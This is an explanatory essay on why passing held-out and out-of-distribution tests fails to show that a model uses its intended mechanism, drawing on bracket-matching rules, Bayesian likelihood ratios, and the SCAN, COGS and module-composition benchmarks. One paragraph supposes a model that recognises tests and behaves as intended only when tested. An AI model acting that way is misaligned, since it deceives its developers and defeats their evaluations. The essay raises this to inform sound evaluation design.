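# When passing a held-out generalization test fails to certify the intended mechanism

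## What passing a held-out test does and does not show

Developers train a machine-learning model on example inputs paired with correct outputs, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its own outputs match. They then run a held-out test, which measures how well the model does on examples kept out of this training data. They do this because a model can memorize its training data, and memorized answers do not show how it will perform on new inputs. A high held-out score rules out plain memorization. However, the model may still reach the right answers by a different procedure from the one its developers intended, and the two procedures may give different answers on inputs outside the test.

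Developers usually create a held-out test by shuffling one dataset and setting part of it aside. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples follow the same distribution as the training examples. Developers can also collect out-of-distribution (OOD) test examples, which differ from the training data in some known way, such as longer sentences or photographs from another country.

A model can be described at three levels, which go back to the vision scientist David Marr. The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs. The algorithm is the sequence of steps that produces the outputs. The implementation is the arrangement of weights and activations that carries out those steps. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 using long multiplication and someone who adds up twenty-four 17s compute the same function with different algorithms. A model's mechanism is its procedure for turning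 inputs into outputs, so a claim about mechanism concerns the algorithm, and sometimes the implementation too. A held-out test records only outputs, so it samples the function at one point per test item.

### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task that shows the difficulty in miniature. The model reads a string of opening and closing brackets and either accepts or rejects it. Write o(j) for the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, c(j) for the number of closing brackets among them, and n for the length of the string. The two rules are:

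- EQUAL-COUNT accepts the string if o(n) = c(n).
- NESTED accepts the string if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The extra condition means that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as you read from left to right. Suppose NESTED is the intended rule.

| String | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED |
|---|---|---|
| `()` | accept | accept |
| `(())` | accept | accept |
| `(()` | reject | reject |
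| `())` | reject | reject |
| `)(` | accept | reject |
| `())(` | accept | reject |
| `))((` | accept | reject |

EQUAL-COUNT accepts every string that NESTED accepts, so the two rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in which some closing bracket comes too early. They disagree on four of the sixteen strings of four brackets, and on about 16% of random strings of twenty brackets. A held-out test made of random strings of this length would expose a counting model within a few dozen items.

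Li and colleagues removed every string on which the two rules disagree from their training and in-distribution test sets. Half of the million training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, and the thousand in-distribution test strings are split the same way. A model can therefore get a perfect in-distribution score by following either rule. A separate out-of-distribution (OOD) set contains a thousand strings on which the rules disagree. The 270 small networks they trained ended up following different rules.

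The same thing happens by accident in real datasets, though less neatly. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds in nature. A model can label nearly all of them correctly from the background alone, and nothing in the data indicates that it should use the object's shape instead.

### How far a pass moves the odds

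The effect of a test result on two competing hypotheses follows from Bayes's theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | intended mechanism) / P(pass | rival mechanism)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds between NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT start even, at 1:1, and the model departs from whichever rule it follows on 1% of items. The first test item is `(())`. A NESTED model and an EQUAL-COUNT model each accept it with probability 0.99, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1. They are still 1:1 after a thousand such items. The same is true if the model never departs from its rule, because it then passes with probability 1 under either rule.

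The string `))((` is a discriminating input, meaning one on which the two mechanisms give different outputs. The correct answer is to reject it. A NESTED model rejects it with probability 0.99 and an EQUAL-COUNT model with probability 0.01, so a pass multiplies the odds of NESTED by 99 and puts its probability at 99%. A thousand non-discriminating inputs could not provide this evidence. If the model had accepted the string, the odds would have gone to 1:99.

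Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) write in *Phantom Evidence* that "evidence lives in the denominator". The fraction is the probability of a pass with the intended mechanism divided by the probability of a pass without it. Any competent model with the mechanism will probably pass, so the numerator is near 1 and hardly varies, and the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the denominator. Their oldest example is Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reading its questioner's body language. Correct taps were about as likely without arithmetic as with it, so more of them would not have helped show that the horse could do arithmetic. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing rests on the same idea. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would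 probably have detected a flaw if there were one.

Multiplying ratios across items is legitimate only if the passes are independent given each hypothesis, and passes that share a shortcut are not. (A shortcut is a rival mechanism that relies on a regularity in the data that need not hold elsewhere.) Some of Li and colleagues' models behaved on the OOD strings as if only the first bracket counted. A rule could compare the totals first and, if they match, accept any string that starts with an opening bracket. It would get every in-distribution item right and also correctly reject `))((`. If NESTED, EQUAL-COUNT and this first-bracket rule start out equally probable, a pass on `))((` leaves NESTED and the first-bracket rule at about 49.7% each and EQUAL-COUNT at about 0.5%. More strings that start with a closing bracket will never separate NESTED from the first-bracket rule. The string `())(`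 does separate them, and a pass on it takes NESTED to about 99%. Each input separates only particular rivals, so a test set full of "hard" items may contain none that tests the rival that matters.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, proves a general version of this result. McCormick's mechanisms are processes in the world that scientists try to infer from data, not procedures inside a model, but the argument applies to any two candidates that produce the same distribution of observations and differ on the question at issue. Any method of choosing between them will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two, whatever the sample size. Because the data have the same distribution under both candidates, the method returns each answer with the same probability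 whichever candidate is true. The probabilities of the two answers sum to at most 1, so at least one answer has a probability of no more than a half, which is the method's success rate when that answer is correct.

McCormick's worked example comes from Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed a pure round-yellow line with a pure wrinkled-green one, then crossed the offspring with one another. The next generation showed the four combinations of shape and color in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Inheritance of two separate factors explains this ratio, but so does an implausible alternative in which shape and color are two weighted coin flips, each giving the dominant trait with probability 3/4 regardless of the parents. The coin flips produce exactly the same ratio (round-yellow, for example, has probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16), so no number of second-generation plants can distinguish the two explanations. A testcross,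 which mates Mendel's hybrids with wrinkled-green plants, can distinguish them because inheritance predicts a quarter of each type, while the coin flips still predict 9/16 round-yellow.

McCormick then trained 60 small neural networks, differing only in random seed, on simulated second-generation plants and had them predict the testcross results. Even the best-scoring networks assigned nearly half the probability to round-yellow on average. McCormick trained another 60 on data that included labeled testcrosses. The best of these assigned close to a quarter of the probability to each type, and their predictions varied far less from one network to another. This is unsurprising, since their training data included that kind of cross, but it shows that adding a new kind of observation reduced an error that more data of the original kind could not.

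### Three claims that a pass may have to support

People use the same test score to support different claims. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat a score as a measurement and ask what must be true for each inference from it to hold.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a passed test is that the model is accurate on similar data. This requires enough test items, drawn independently from one distribution and independent of the model. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 such items, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%, whether it is a counting model or a nesting model.

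Accuracy on different data is a second and harder claim, and it needs evidence that performance holds up across the relevant changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, an image collection that was for years the standard benchmark in computer vision. When researchers built a new test set by imitating the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. If performance drops that much on a faithful imitation, a test score is weak evidence about performance on a distribution nobody has tried. In the bracket task, the same model can be right on every in-distribution string and wrong on every OOD one.

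The third claim, that the model uses a particular mechanism, is not among the five inferences Freiesleben and Zezulka analyze, which range from generalization to practical decisions. Success on a shifted test set rules out only the alternative mechanisms that fail on that set, though people often offer OOD accuracy as proof of a particular mechanism. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares this to testing a child who seems to have grasped a general method. If the child later fails on a new version of the task, the right conclusion is that the first test didn't check whether the child had grasped the method.

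Often nobody needs the third claim. A company that sorts its mail with a classifier can rely on the first claim indefinitely if the mail comes from the same stream every week and staff check a random sample. Sometimes several algorithms are also equally acceptable. One algorithm for checking bracket nesting keeps a running depth, adds one for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, and rejects the string if the depth falls below zero or ends above it. Another deletes adjacent pairs `()` until none is left and accepts if the string is then empty. Anyone who wants correct verdicts should be indifferent between the two. McCormick argues in general that mechanisms that give the same answer to the question someone is asking are equivalent for that question.

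The claim about mechanism is necessary when no one can sample the conditions of use beforehand, as with rare emergencies or an AI system that will have more freedom in deployment than it had in any test. In those cases, knowing the mechanism would justify a prediction. The claim is also necessary when the question is about the model's internals, such as whether a hidden mechanism underlies good behavior.

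### Writing down the mechanism and its rivals

"The model understands nesting" is not a claim that a test can refute. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to state the operation that they think a component performs and to derive predictions that competing accounts do not share, including what should stay unchanged. McCormick proposes that every mechanistic explanation come with a "mechanism card". It states the assumptions about the mechanism, the assumptions about how the observations arise from it, and what remains undecided even if all of these hold. A card is incomplete without at least one falsifier, an observation that would rule the mechanism out. For the brackets, an adaptation of the card might read:

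- **Intended mechanism:** the model tracks nesting depth from left to right and rejects if the depth falls below zero or ends above it.
- **Scope:** strings of up to 40 brackets.
- **Rivals that differ on some input:** comparing totals, which `))((` exposes; comparing totals and then checking the first bracket, which `())(` exposes.
- **Rival that never differs in output:** deleting adjacent pairs.
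- **Falsifier:** the model accepts strings like `())(` much more often than its ordinary 1% error rate would explain.

A properly nested string of 40 brackets, the longest within the scope, is at most 20 deep. A model that loses track beyond depth 20 therefore behaves exactly like the intended one on every string within the scope, but fails on longer strings that nest deeper.

The card has to come before the test because a likelihood ratio is the same whether or not someone picked the result after seeing it, as Kamitani and Shirakawa point out. Suppose a team runs twenty independent discriminating tests and reports one that the model passed. A rival with a 1% chance of passing each test will pass at least one 18% of the time, so the ratio drops from 99 to about 5.5.

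No list of rival explanations for a passed test is ever complete. For decades, psychologists took certain human behaviors as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks without built-in symbols now produce these behaviors too, so the case for symbolic algorithms in the mind needs new kinds of evidence. The behaviors had not changed, but they became weaker evidence for symbols once another mechanism could also produce them.

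### Rivals that no input can separate

Depth-tracking and pair-deletion compute the same function, so no input can distinguish them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed an exact case with two small networks. One has four noisy units that feed back into one another, and the other is a one-way chain. At the delay used to read the output, both give the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of such trials gives any evidence about which network is which. Recording one interior unit gives expected odds of 20:1 for the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

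Their theory uses the likelihood ratio to bound the number of trials needed to certify a claim, meaning to establish it with a stated probability of error, α. For a given kind of experiment, let D* be the average log-likelihood ratio per trial between the true mechanism and the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, with the trials chosen as well as possible. If D* is zero, no amount of data of that kind can certify the claim. If D* is positive, certification takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

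With EQUAL-COUNT as the only rival and the same 1% error rate as before, each discriminating string provides about 4.5 units of evidence (in natural logarithms), so one or two are enough for α = 0.05. If only one test item in a thousand is discriminating and the tester cannot identify it, the test needs at least roughly 665 items. If no items are discriminating, no number of them is enough. This is true of every possible test set for depth-tracking and pair-deletion, so only evidence from inside the model can show which of the two it uses.

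### Finite data always fit many hypotheses

A skeptic may find this too optimistic, because for any string the test left out, the rule "NESTED, but accept this one string" also passes. There are as many such rules as there are untested strings. Teney and colleagues agree that a finite set of examples almost never determines a task, and that without further assumptions, in-distribution accuracy cannot select the model that will do best out of distribution.

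The objection is correct, but it applies equally to every inference from data to mechanism in any science, so it can't be used to distinguish a good test from a bad one. A tester needs to know how probable training makes each rival, which the formula represents as the prior odds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes how, in modern networks, many possible models fit the training data perfectly but disagree elsewhere. Training arrives at some of these models far more readily than others, a tendency called the network's inductive bias.

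One way to study which functions a network favours is to set its weights at random many times and count how often each function comes up. Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs and found a bias towards simple functions. But the simple function need not be the intended one, since a rule based on counting is arguably simpler than one based on nesting.

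Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more usable account. They model training as a search for the shortest total description of the data, which combines the bits needed to state a rule with the extra bits needed for each example where the rule's predictions are wrong or uncertain. With few examples, the length of the rule matters most, so a simple shortcut gives the shortest description. With more examples, the shortcut's errors add up until a more complex and more accurate rule gives a shorter total. They tested this on images of handwritten digits with two added cues, a color that was easy to use and a watermark that was hard to learn, and the networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that more data does not always help, because past a certain point the learner abandons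 the digit's shape for complex cues that are specific to the training environments.

In the bracket example, suppose that NESTED takes 500 bits more to state than EQUAL-COUNT. Neither rule makes errors on Li and colleagues' training data, so both need the same number of bits to encode it, and the simpler EQUAL-COUNT stays ahead at any sample size. Each discriminating example added to the training data takes about 6.6 more bits to encode under EQUAL-COUNT than under NESTED (the base-2 logarithm of the 99 above), so about 75 of them reverse the preference. Inputs that would separate the rules in a test therefore also change which rule training is likely to produce if they are included in the training data.

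Such figures should not inspire much confidence in any particular prior. "Simple" has no single meaning for a network, and in Li and colleagues' models the number of layers, the penalty on large weights and even the random seed affected which rule the models learned. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that a preference for simple functions helps only where it matches the structure of the domain, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls identifying such a bias only a starting point for explaining generalization. McCormick seems right that someone who picks one mechanism because it is simplest is making an assumption, and should say which notion of simplicity they are using, which alternatives remain without that assumption, and what observation would count against the choice.

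A rough prior is still useful. If training favors the counting rule by 9 to 1, a single pass on `))((` brings the odds to 11:1 for nesting instead of 99:1, and a second, independent discriminating item more than makes up the difference. A tester can reasonably ignore the rule with one arbitrary exception, because the exception takes extra bits to state and doesn't improve performance in training, which makes the rule's prior tiny. That reasoning fails when training gives the model a use for the exception. A model that can recognize tests could follow the rule "behave as intended when tested, and otherwise pursue something else", and if training rewards only the behavior that developers check, nothing in training counts against that rule.

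## Designing a held-out split that can tell rival mechanisms apart

We can list the strings on which the two bracket rules disagree because we can write both rules down. Nobody can write out the rival procedures for understanding English or running a program that completely, so researchers usually keep whole kinds of combination out of training and test the model on those. They hope that a model that has learned the parts and the rules for combining them will pass, while a model that has memorized patterns will fail. The ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization, and much of what researchers know about designing splits comes from benchmarks for it that turned out to measure something else.

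### Systematic behavior and systematic representations

These benchmarks go back to an argument in the philosophy of mind. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and explained it by the structure of mental representations. In their account, both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, and the mind performs operations that depend on the arrangement. They thought a system without structured representations would be very unlikely to behave this way.

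Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the original claim about systematicity concerned representations, but the benchmarks it inspired measure behavior. Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, as psychologists found with animals. To test whether an animal grasped "same" and "different", they showed it a pair of items and had it choose which of two other pairs had the same relation. Some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items in a set were, without comparing relations.

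Vegner and colleagues grade benchmarks using three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

- **Weak systematicity** covers new combinations of words in which each word stays in a position it already occupied in training. A system trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only this much to process "Mary loves John".
- **Quasi-systematicity** extends this to sentences with embedded clauses, under the same restriction.
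- **Strong systematicity** covers words in positions that they never occupied in training.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example:

`jump opposite left and walk thrice` → `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`

Lake and Baroni used a small grammar and a vocabulary of 13 words to generate 20,910 commands. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways and trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time.

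| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more actions than any training command | 20.8% |
| Every longer command that contains "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command that contains "jump" | 1.2% |

For the "jump" split, the training set contained the bare command "jump" along with commands such as "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set contained commands such as "jump twice". The "turn left" split worked the same way.

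The random split was easy because its test commands closely resembled the training commands. Even when Lake and Baroni trained on 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in the training set, about eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests only weak systematicity.

The score on "turn left" was higher, at 90%, but the action LTURN appears throughout the training data, since "walk left" translates to LTURN WALK, whereas JUMP appears only with the bare command. In a representative run, Lake and Baroni found that all 45 errors were on commands that joined something to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a mistake it would not make if it had learned a general rule for "and". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a similar result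 for convolutional networks, which did better on SCAN than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, noticed that the next action in SCAN rarely depends on which actions the network has already produced. To test this, they cut the connection that feeds a network's previous output back into it. Without it, the networks still scored 100% on the random split. On the "turn left" split, one type of network scored 91% with the connection cut and 59% with it intact.

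Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task, so that networks had to recover a command from its actions. Previous outputs matter here because the choice between "and" and "after" depends on which half of the command the network has already written. On the reversed task's random split, intact networks with the same attention mechanism scored 99.8%, while the cut-down ones scored between 51% and 61%. Bastings and colleagues suggest that a network can pass the original task by moving a pointer along the command and translating it word by word. If so, a high SCAN score is weak evidence of systematicity.

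### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used something closer to natural language. In COGS a model converts an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom:

`A hedgehog ate the cake` → `*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The agent is the one who acts, and the theme is the thing acted on. Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the".

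The generalization set covers 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences of each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning a familiar word appears in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training but is the object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training sentence does. Kim and Linzen trained recurrent networks and a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). All scored 96–99% on an ordinary held-out test but averaged only 16–35% on the generalization set. Kim and Linzen concluded that doing better would probably require models with a stronger bias toward structure.

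Some of this failure came from how COGS writes its formulas rather than from meaning. Each variable consists of an "x", an underscore and a position number, and the first two symbols carry no information. When Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) deleted them throughout in *ReCOGS*, a transformer's accuracy on one lexical test rose from 62% to 81%. Deeper nesting also makes sentences longer, so the correct formulas contain position numbers that are rare or missing in training. A model could work out the meaning of such a sentence and still be marked wrong because it had never learned to write a number such as 40.

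Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work that raised overall accuracy from 35% to 81% by changing training details. But in their table, the model from that work still scores zero on all three structural kinds. Since 18 of the 21 kinds are lexical, a model can score 81% overall without solving any structural sentences.

Passing COGS is also ambiguous. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the lexical cases only require filling fixed templates, while the structural cases need a parser that builds up meanings compositionally. But in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) handles nearly all of the structural cases without building a tree, using a program written in RASP, a language that only allows operations a transformer can carry out. The program compares each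 sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun followed by a certain type of verb and another noun. When working out who did what, it skips any noun that comes after a preposition. Without this rule, it would interpret "The cake on the table burned" as saying that the table burned.

On a version of COGS with the same sentences and equivalent formulas, the program got everything right on the ordinary test and on both kinds of deeper nesting, and 92% on phrases moved from object to subject. Bruns wrote the program by hand, so these results don't show that trained transformers work the same way. Transformers trained on this version averaged only about 20% on the moved phrases. But the program's results do mean that a near-perfect structural score would be weak evidence that a model builds trees.

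Such a score could still support the more modest claim that behavior is systematic. The program treats "the cake" the same way wherever it appears, even though its procedure isn't hierarchical. To find out whether a model builds trees, a researcher could start with the 78 sentences out of 1,000 that the program got wrong, because flat matching and a correct parser disagree on those.

### New sequences that compute old functions

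In SCAN and COGS, a test item counts as unseen if its particular arrangement of words never occurred in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that a model can pass many such items without composing anything.

In their task, a model receives a string of letters and a list of modules, which are basic functions such as sorting the letters. It must output the result of applying the modules in order. The researchers trained direct models on only the final output and step-by-step models on the result after each module.

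Two sequences of modules are composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input under consideration. The shared-equivalence fraction, δ, measures how much of a test set repeats functions from training:

δ = (number of test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence) / (number of test sequences)

Here is an invented example with three modules. "Sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, "reverse" turns the string around, and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Suppose for now that no string contains a z. There are six ways to apply two different modules in order, and the table shows three ways to split them.

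| Sequence | Output for `cab` | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reverse, then shift | `cbd` | train | test | train |
| shift, then reverse | `cbd` | test | test | train |
| sort, then shift | `bcd` | train | train | train |
| shift, then sort | `bcd` | test | train | train |
| reverse, then sort | `abc` | train | train | test |
| sort, then reverse | `cba` | test | test | test |
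| **δ** | | **2/3** | **0** | **0** |

All three splits meet the usual standard for fairness because no test sequence appears in training. But in split A, two of the three test sequences compute a function that the model has already learned from a different sequence. A model that ignores module order would get both right. In splits B and C, every test sequence computes a new function.

Splits B and C differ in module coverage, which is the extent to which modules appear in the same positions, and next to the same neighbors, in training as in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each position, it is the sum over modules of

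p(test) × ln[p(test) / p(train)]

where p is how often the module occupies that position. They average this over positions. The result is zero if the frequencies match and infinite if the test puts a module somewhere training never did.

In split B, "reverse" comes second in two test sequences but never in training. A model might fail this test because it has never applied "reverse" to another module's output, rather than because it can't compose. In split C, every module occupies both positions in training. "Sort" and "reverse" each come first a quarter of the time in training and half of the time in the test, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence for the second position is the same. The training and test frequencies don't match perfectly, but a failure on split C would be easier to interpret than one on split B.

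Pruthi and colleagues do a similar calculation for adjacent pairs of modules. This helps little when sequences have only two modules, because every unseen sequence is then also an unseen pair.

### Zero on one set of functions, 80% on another

Pruthi and colleagues trained small three-layer transformers on sequences of two to six modules, using two sets of six modules. One set consisted of random bijections, which are lookup tables that replace each letter so that no two letters have the same replacement. Applying several tables in a row is the same as applying one new table, and when the researchers compared all the sequences on 1,000 random strings, they found no two that matched. Even a random split of these sequences therefore has δ = 0. The other set consisted of string functions: sort, shift, concatenate, union, filter (which keeps only the vowels) and mode (which returns the most frequent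 letter). Many sequences of these functions are equivalent to one another.

With bijections and a random 80/20 split, direct models scored exactly 0% on unseen module sequences of every length. They scored 90–100% on new strings when the module sequence had appeared in training. Adding a module that does nothing, as padding, raised accuracy on unseen sequences to nearly 100%. Moving the padding around creates a new sequence that computes a function already seen in training.

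The string-function experiments used sequences of six modules and varied δ directly by swapping members of equivalence classes between the training and test sets. The accuracy of direct models rose from about zero with no sharing to roughly 80% with complete sharing. Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained language model, showed the same trend after fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed below 100% partly because some classes had only four to six members, too few to learn from, and partly because some equivalences hold for only some of the inputs.

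The direct models seem to score zero because they learn which function each familiar sequence computes and treat a new sequence like the familiar ones it resembles. This seems more likely than three layers being too few to apply six lookup tables in a single pass, since the direct models also scored zero with just two modules, and 12-layer models showed similar trends. A model that relies on resemblance in this way will probably pass a test with δ near 1 and fail one with δ = 0.

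### How similar counts as equivalent

In practice, two functions are often equivalent on only some inputs. In the invented example, "sort, then shift" and "shift, then sort" give different results on any string that contains a z, because shift turns z into a. Pruthi and colleagues used strings of six different letters, and 20 out of 26 such strings (77%) contain no z, so the two orders agree on them. An experimenter has to decide whether this much agreement makes the two orders equivalent.

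Pruthi and colleagues ran each pair of sequences on 1,000 inputs and linked the pair if their outputs matched more often than a threshold. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed one class. They then built splits with 0% and 100% sharing at five thresholds and measured the accuracy of direct models.

| Threshold for calling two sequences equivalent | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
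| Accuracy on the "0% shared" split | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on the "100% shared" split | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the two orders of sort and shift count as different functions, so one can go into training and the other into a test set labeled "0% shared". A model that has learned the first will then get about three-quarters of the answers right on the second. Overlaps like this explain how a split with nominally no sharing can produce a score of 0.84. At a threshold of 0.01, the same label produces 0.04. (The paper's text gives these two figures as 0.85 and 0.01, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

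A drawback of the low threshold is that keeping classes apart probably also changes which modules appear at the end of sequences. In the two classes that the paper displays, the sequences in a class usually end with the same few modules. Some of the drop on string functions may therefore come from poorer coverage. The zero on bijections is less ambiguous evidence, because a random split leaves coverage roughly even.

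Coverage matters in its own right. When the researchers made certain modules more common at certain positions in training than in the test, accuracy fell steadily as the gap grew, for both direct and step-by-step models.

Step-by-step models otherwise did much better, and were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the length they trained on, even with bijections. They did worse on other lengths, where the padding changes how often each module occupies each position. On string functions, they got the final answer right more often than they got all the steps right, so they sometimes reached a correct output through incorrect intermediate strings. With bijections, the two scores were identical. Training a model to write out its steps therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer depends on them, and this is easy to miss on a benchmark that has many equivalences and scores only the final answer.

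### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

To see whether this affects larger models, Pruthi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark built from problems on programming websites. One of its tasks is to predict what a piece of code will output. The benchmark contains several people's solutions to each problem, which are equivalent because they compute the same function in different ways.

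The researchers chose nine functions with six solutions each and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on three datasets of equal size. The first dataset included no solutions to these functions, the second included four solutions to each of five functions, and the third included four solutions to each of the nine. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when the model had trained on other solutions to the same function, and barely rose otherwise. The pattern held when random strings replaced the function names, so the model wasn't simply linking names to answers.

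This evidence is suggestive but weaker than that from the experiments with small transformers. Solutions to the same problem sometimes used different libraries and had quite different structures, and the researchers could not control length, order or coverage. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. A few functions, such as `minLength`, improved without any leaked solutions, possibly because similar functions were in the training data under other names. The researchers also assume that Llama had no earlier training on predicting code output. They support this with its performance before fine-tuning, but that can't establish what was in its pretraining data.

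### A ladder of difficulty

Experimenters can also grade a split by how closely its test items resemble the training data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) does this for images. Suppose a model has to report the size, shape and color of an object, and the test includes a small blue cube. One experimenter might remove only small blue cubes from training, leaving in small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue spheres. Another might remove all small cubes, all blue cubes and all small blue objects. Neither model would have seen a small blue cube in training, but the second test is much harder.

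The researchers describe the difference with a similarity index, c. For a task with I attributes, c is the smallest number of attribute values that a test item may share with its closest training item. It forms a ladder:

- At c = 0, the test can include attribute values that training lacked altogether, such as a new color.
- At c = 1, some test items share only one value with anything in training.
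- From c = 2 to I − 1, every test item shares at least two values with some training item.
- At c = I, the test is in-distribution.

Different values of c rule out different rival mechanisms. For example, a model might have a single internal feature for "small cube" and no separate features for "small" and "cube". With three attributes and c = 2, this model can still recognize a small blue cube, because the training set contained small cubes in other colors. With c = 1 it can't, because the training set contained no small cubes.

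Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets, keeping the amount and variety of training data fixed as c changed. No model generalized properly at c = 0, and almost all were perfect at c = I. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% for every value from 2 to I − 1, but their accuracy dropped at c = 1. Earlier studies had used different values of c without reporting them, which makes their results hard to compare. The method requires labels for the attributes that generate the data, which are often unavailable outside artificial datasets.

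### A perfect score without compositional features

A model can pass a held-out test for the wrong reason even when the test examples are far from the training data. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, made pictures of a single colored object on a black canvas and trained networks to move the object six pixels left or up. Shape, color and direction each had two options, giving eight combinations, and the networks trained on four of them. The most distant test combination shared only one of its three values with the nearest training combination.

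Four of the networks, including a transformer and a model designed to separate images into objects, got every picture wrong on that combination, while a network the researchers built got every picture right. Their network could only rearrange whole rows and whole columns of pixels, which is well suited to moving things left or up. When they trained the same design to rotate objects, it did not generalize meaningfully.

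The final layer of this network records which input pixel each output pixel came from, which let the researchers see how it worked. The network moved rows and columns of the background along with the object, and never treated the object as separate. Because the background is solid black, the result looks the same as if only the object had moved. With a patterned background, the two procedures would produce different pictures. The distance between the training and test combinations did not help distinguish the two procedures, because moving the background too works equally well for every combination of shape, color and direction.

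### Building the split

**Researchers can define novelty by function.** Before dividing the data, they can run the candidate items on a shared sample of inputs and record how often each pair gives the same output. Items that behave alike should go on the same side of the split, and δ should be calculated at several thresholds, because a single threshold can hide most of the overlap. This is possible for programs and other tasks that a computer can execute. For language, a practical substitute is to write down a specific rival mechanism, as Bruns did, and keep the items on which it gives a wrong answer. Nobody knows which functions a pretrained model has already learned, so freshly generated functions, such as random lookup tables, are safer than familiar ones. Vegner and colleagues think that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

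**The next step is to check coverage** by counting how often each part appears in each position and next to each neighbor, in both training and test. This check has to follow grouping by function because keeping equivalent items together can push a module out of some positions, as it did in split B. If a test item requires something that never occurs in training, the options are to add training examples that supply it or to remove the item. The check should also cover the symbols in the answers, since unfamiliar position numbers were enough to make models fail COGS.

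A single split tests one combination of δ, coverage and distance, and a model might pass or fail it for reasons unrelated to the mechanism in question. It is better to build several splits of the same size, varying one of these factors at a time, and to train with several random seeds on each. It also helps to rewrite the answers in an equivalent format, as Wu and colleagues did, because a large change in score means the test was partly measuring the format.

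**Reporting results by degree of shift makes them easier to interpret.** In one set of runs with string functions, the direct models that Pruthi and colleagues trained scored 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, 10% when half did, 45% when seven in ten did, and 78% when all did. A single random split would have produced one score somewhere along this curve, and readers couldn't have told where. Only the 0.4% measures how well the models compose known modules into functions that were absent from training.

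## Checking whether a model without the mechanism can pass

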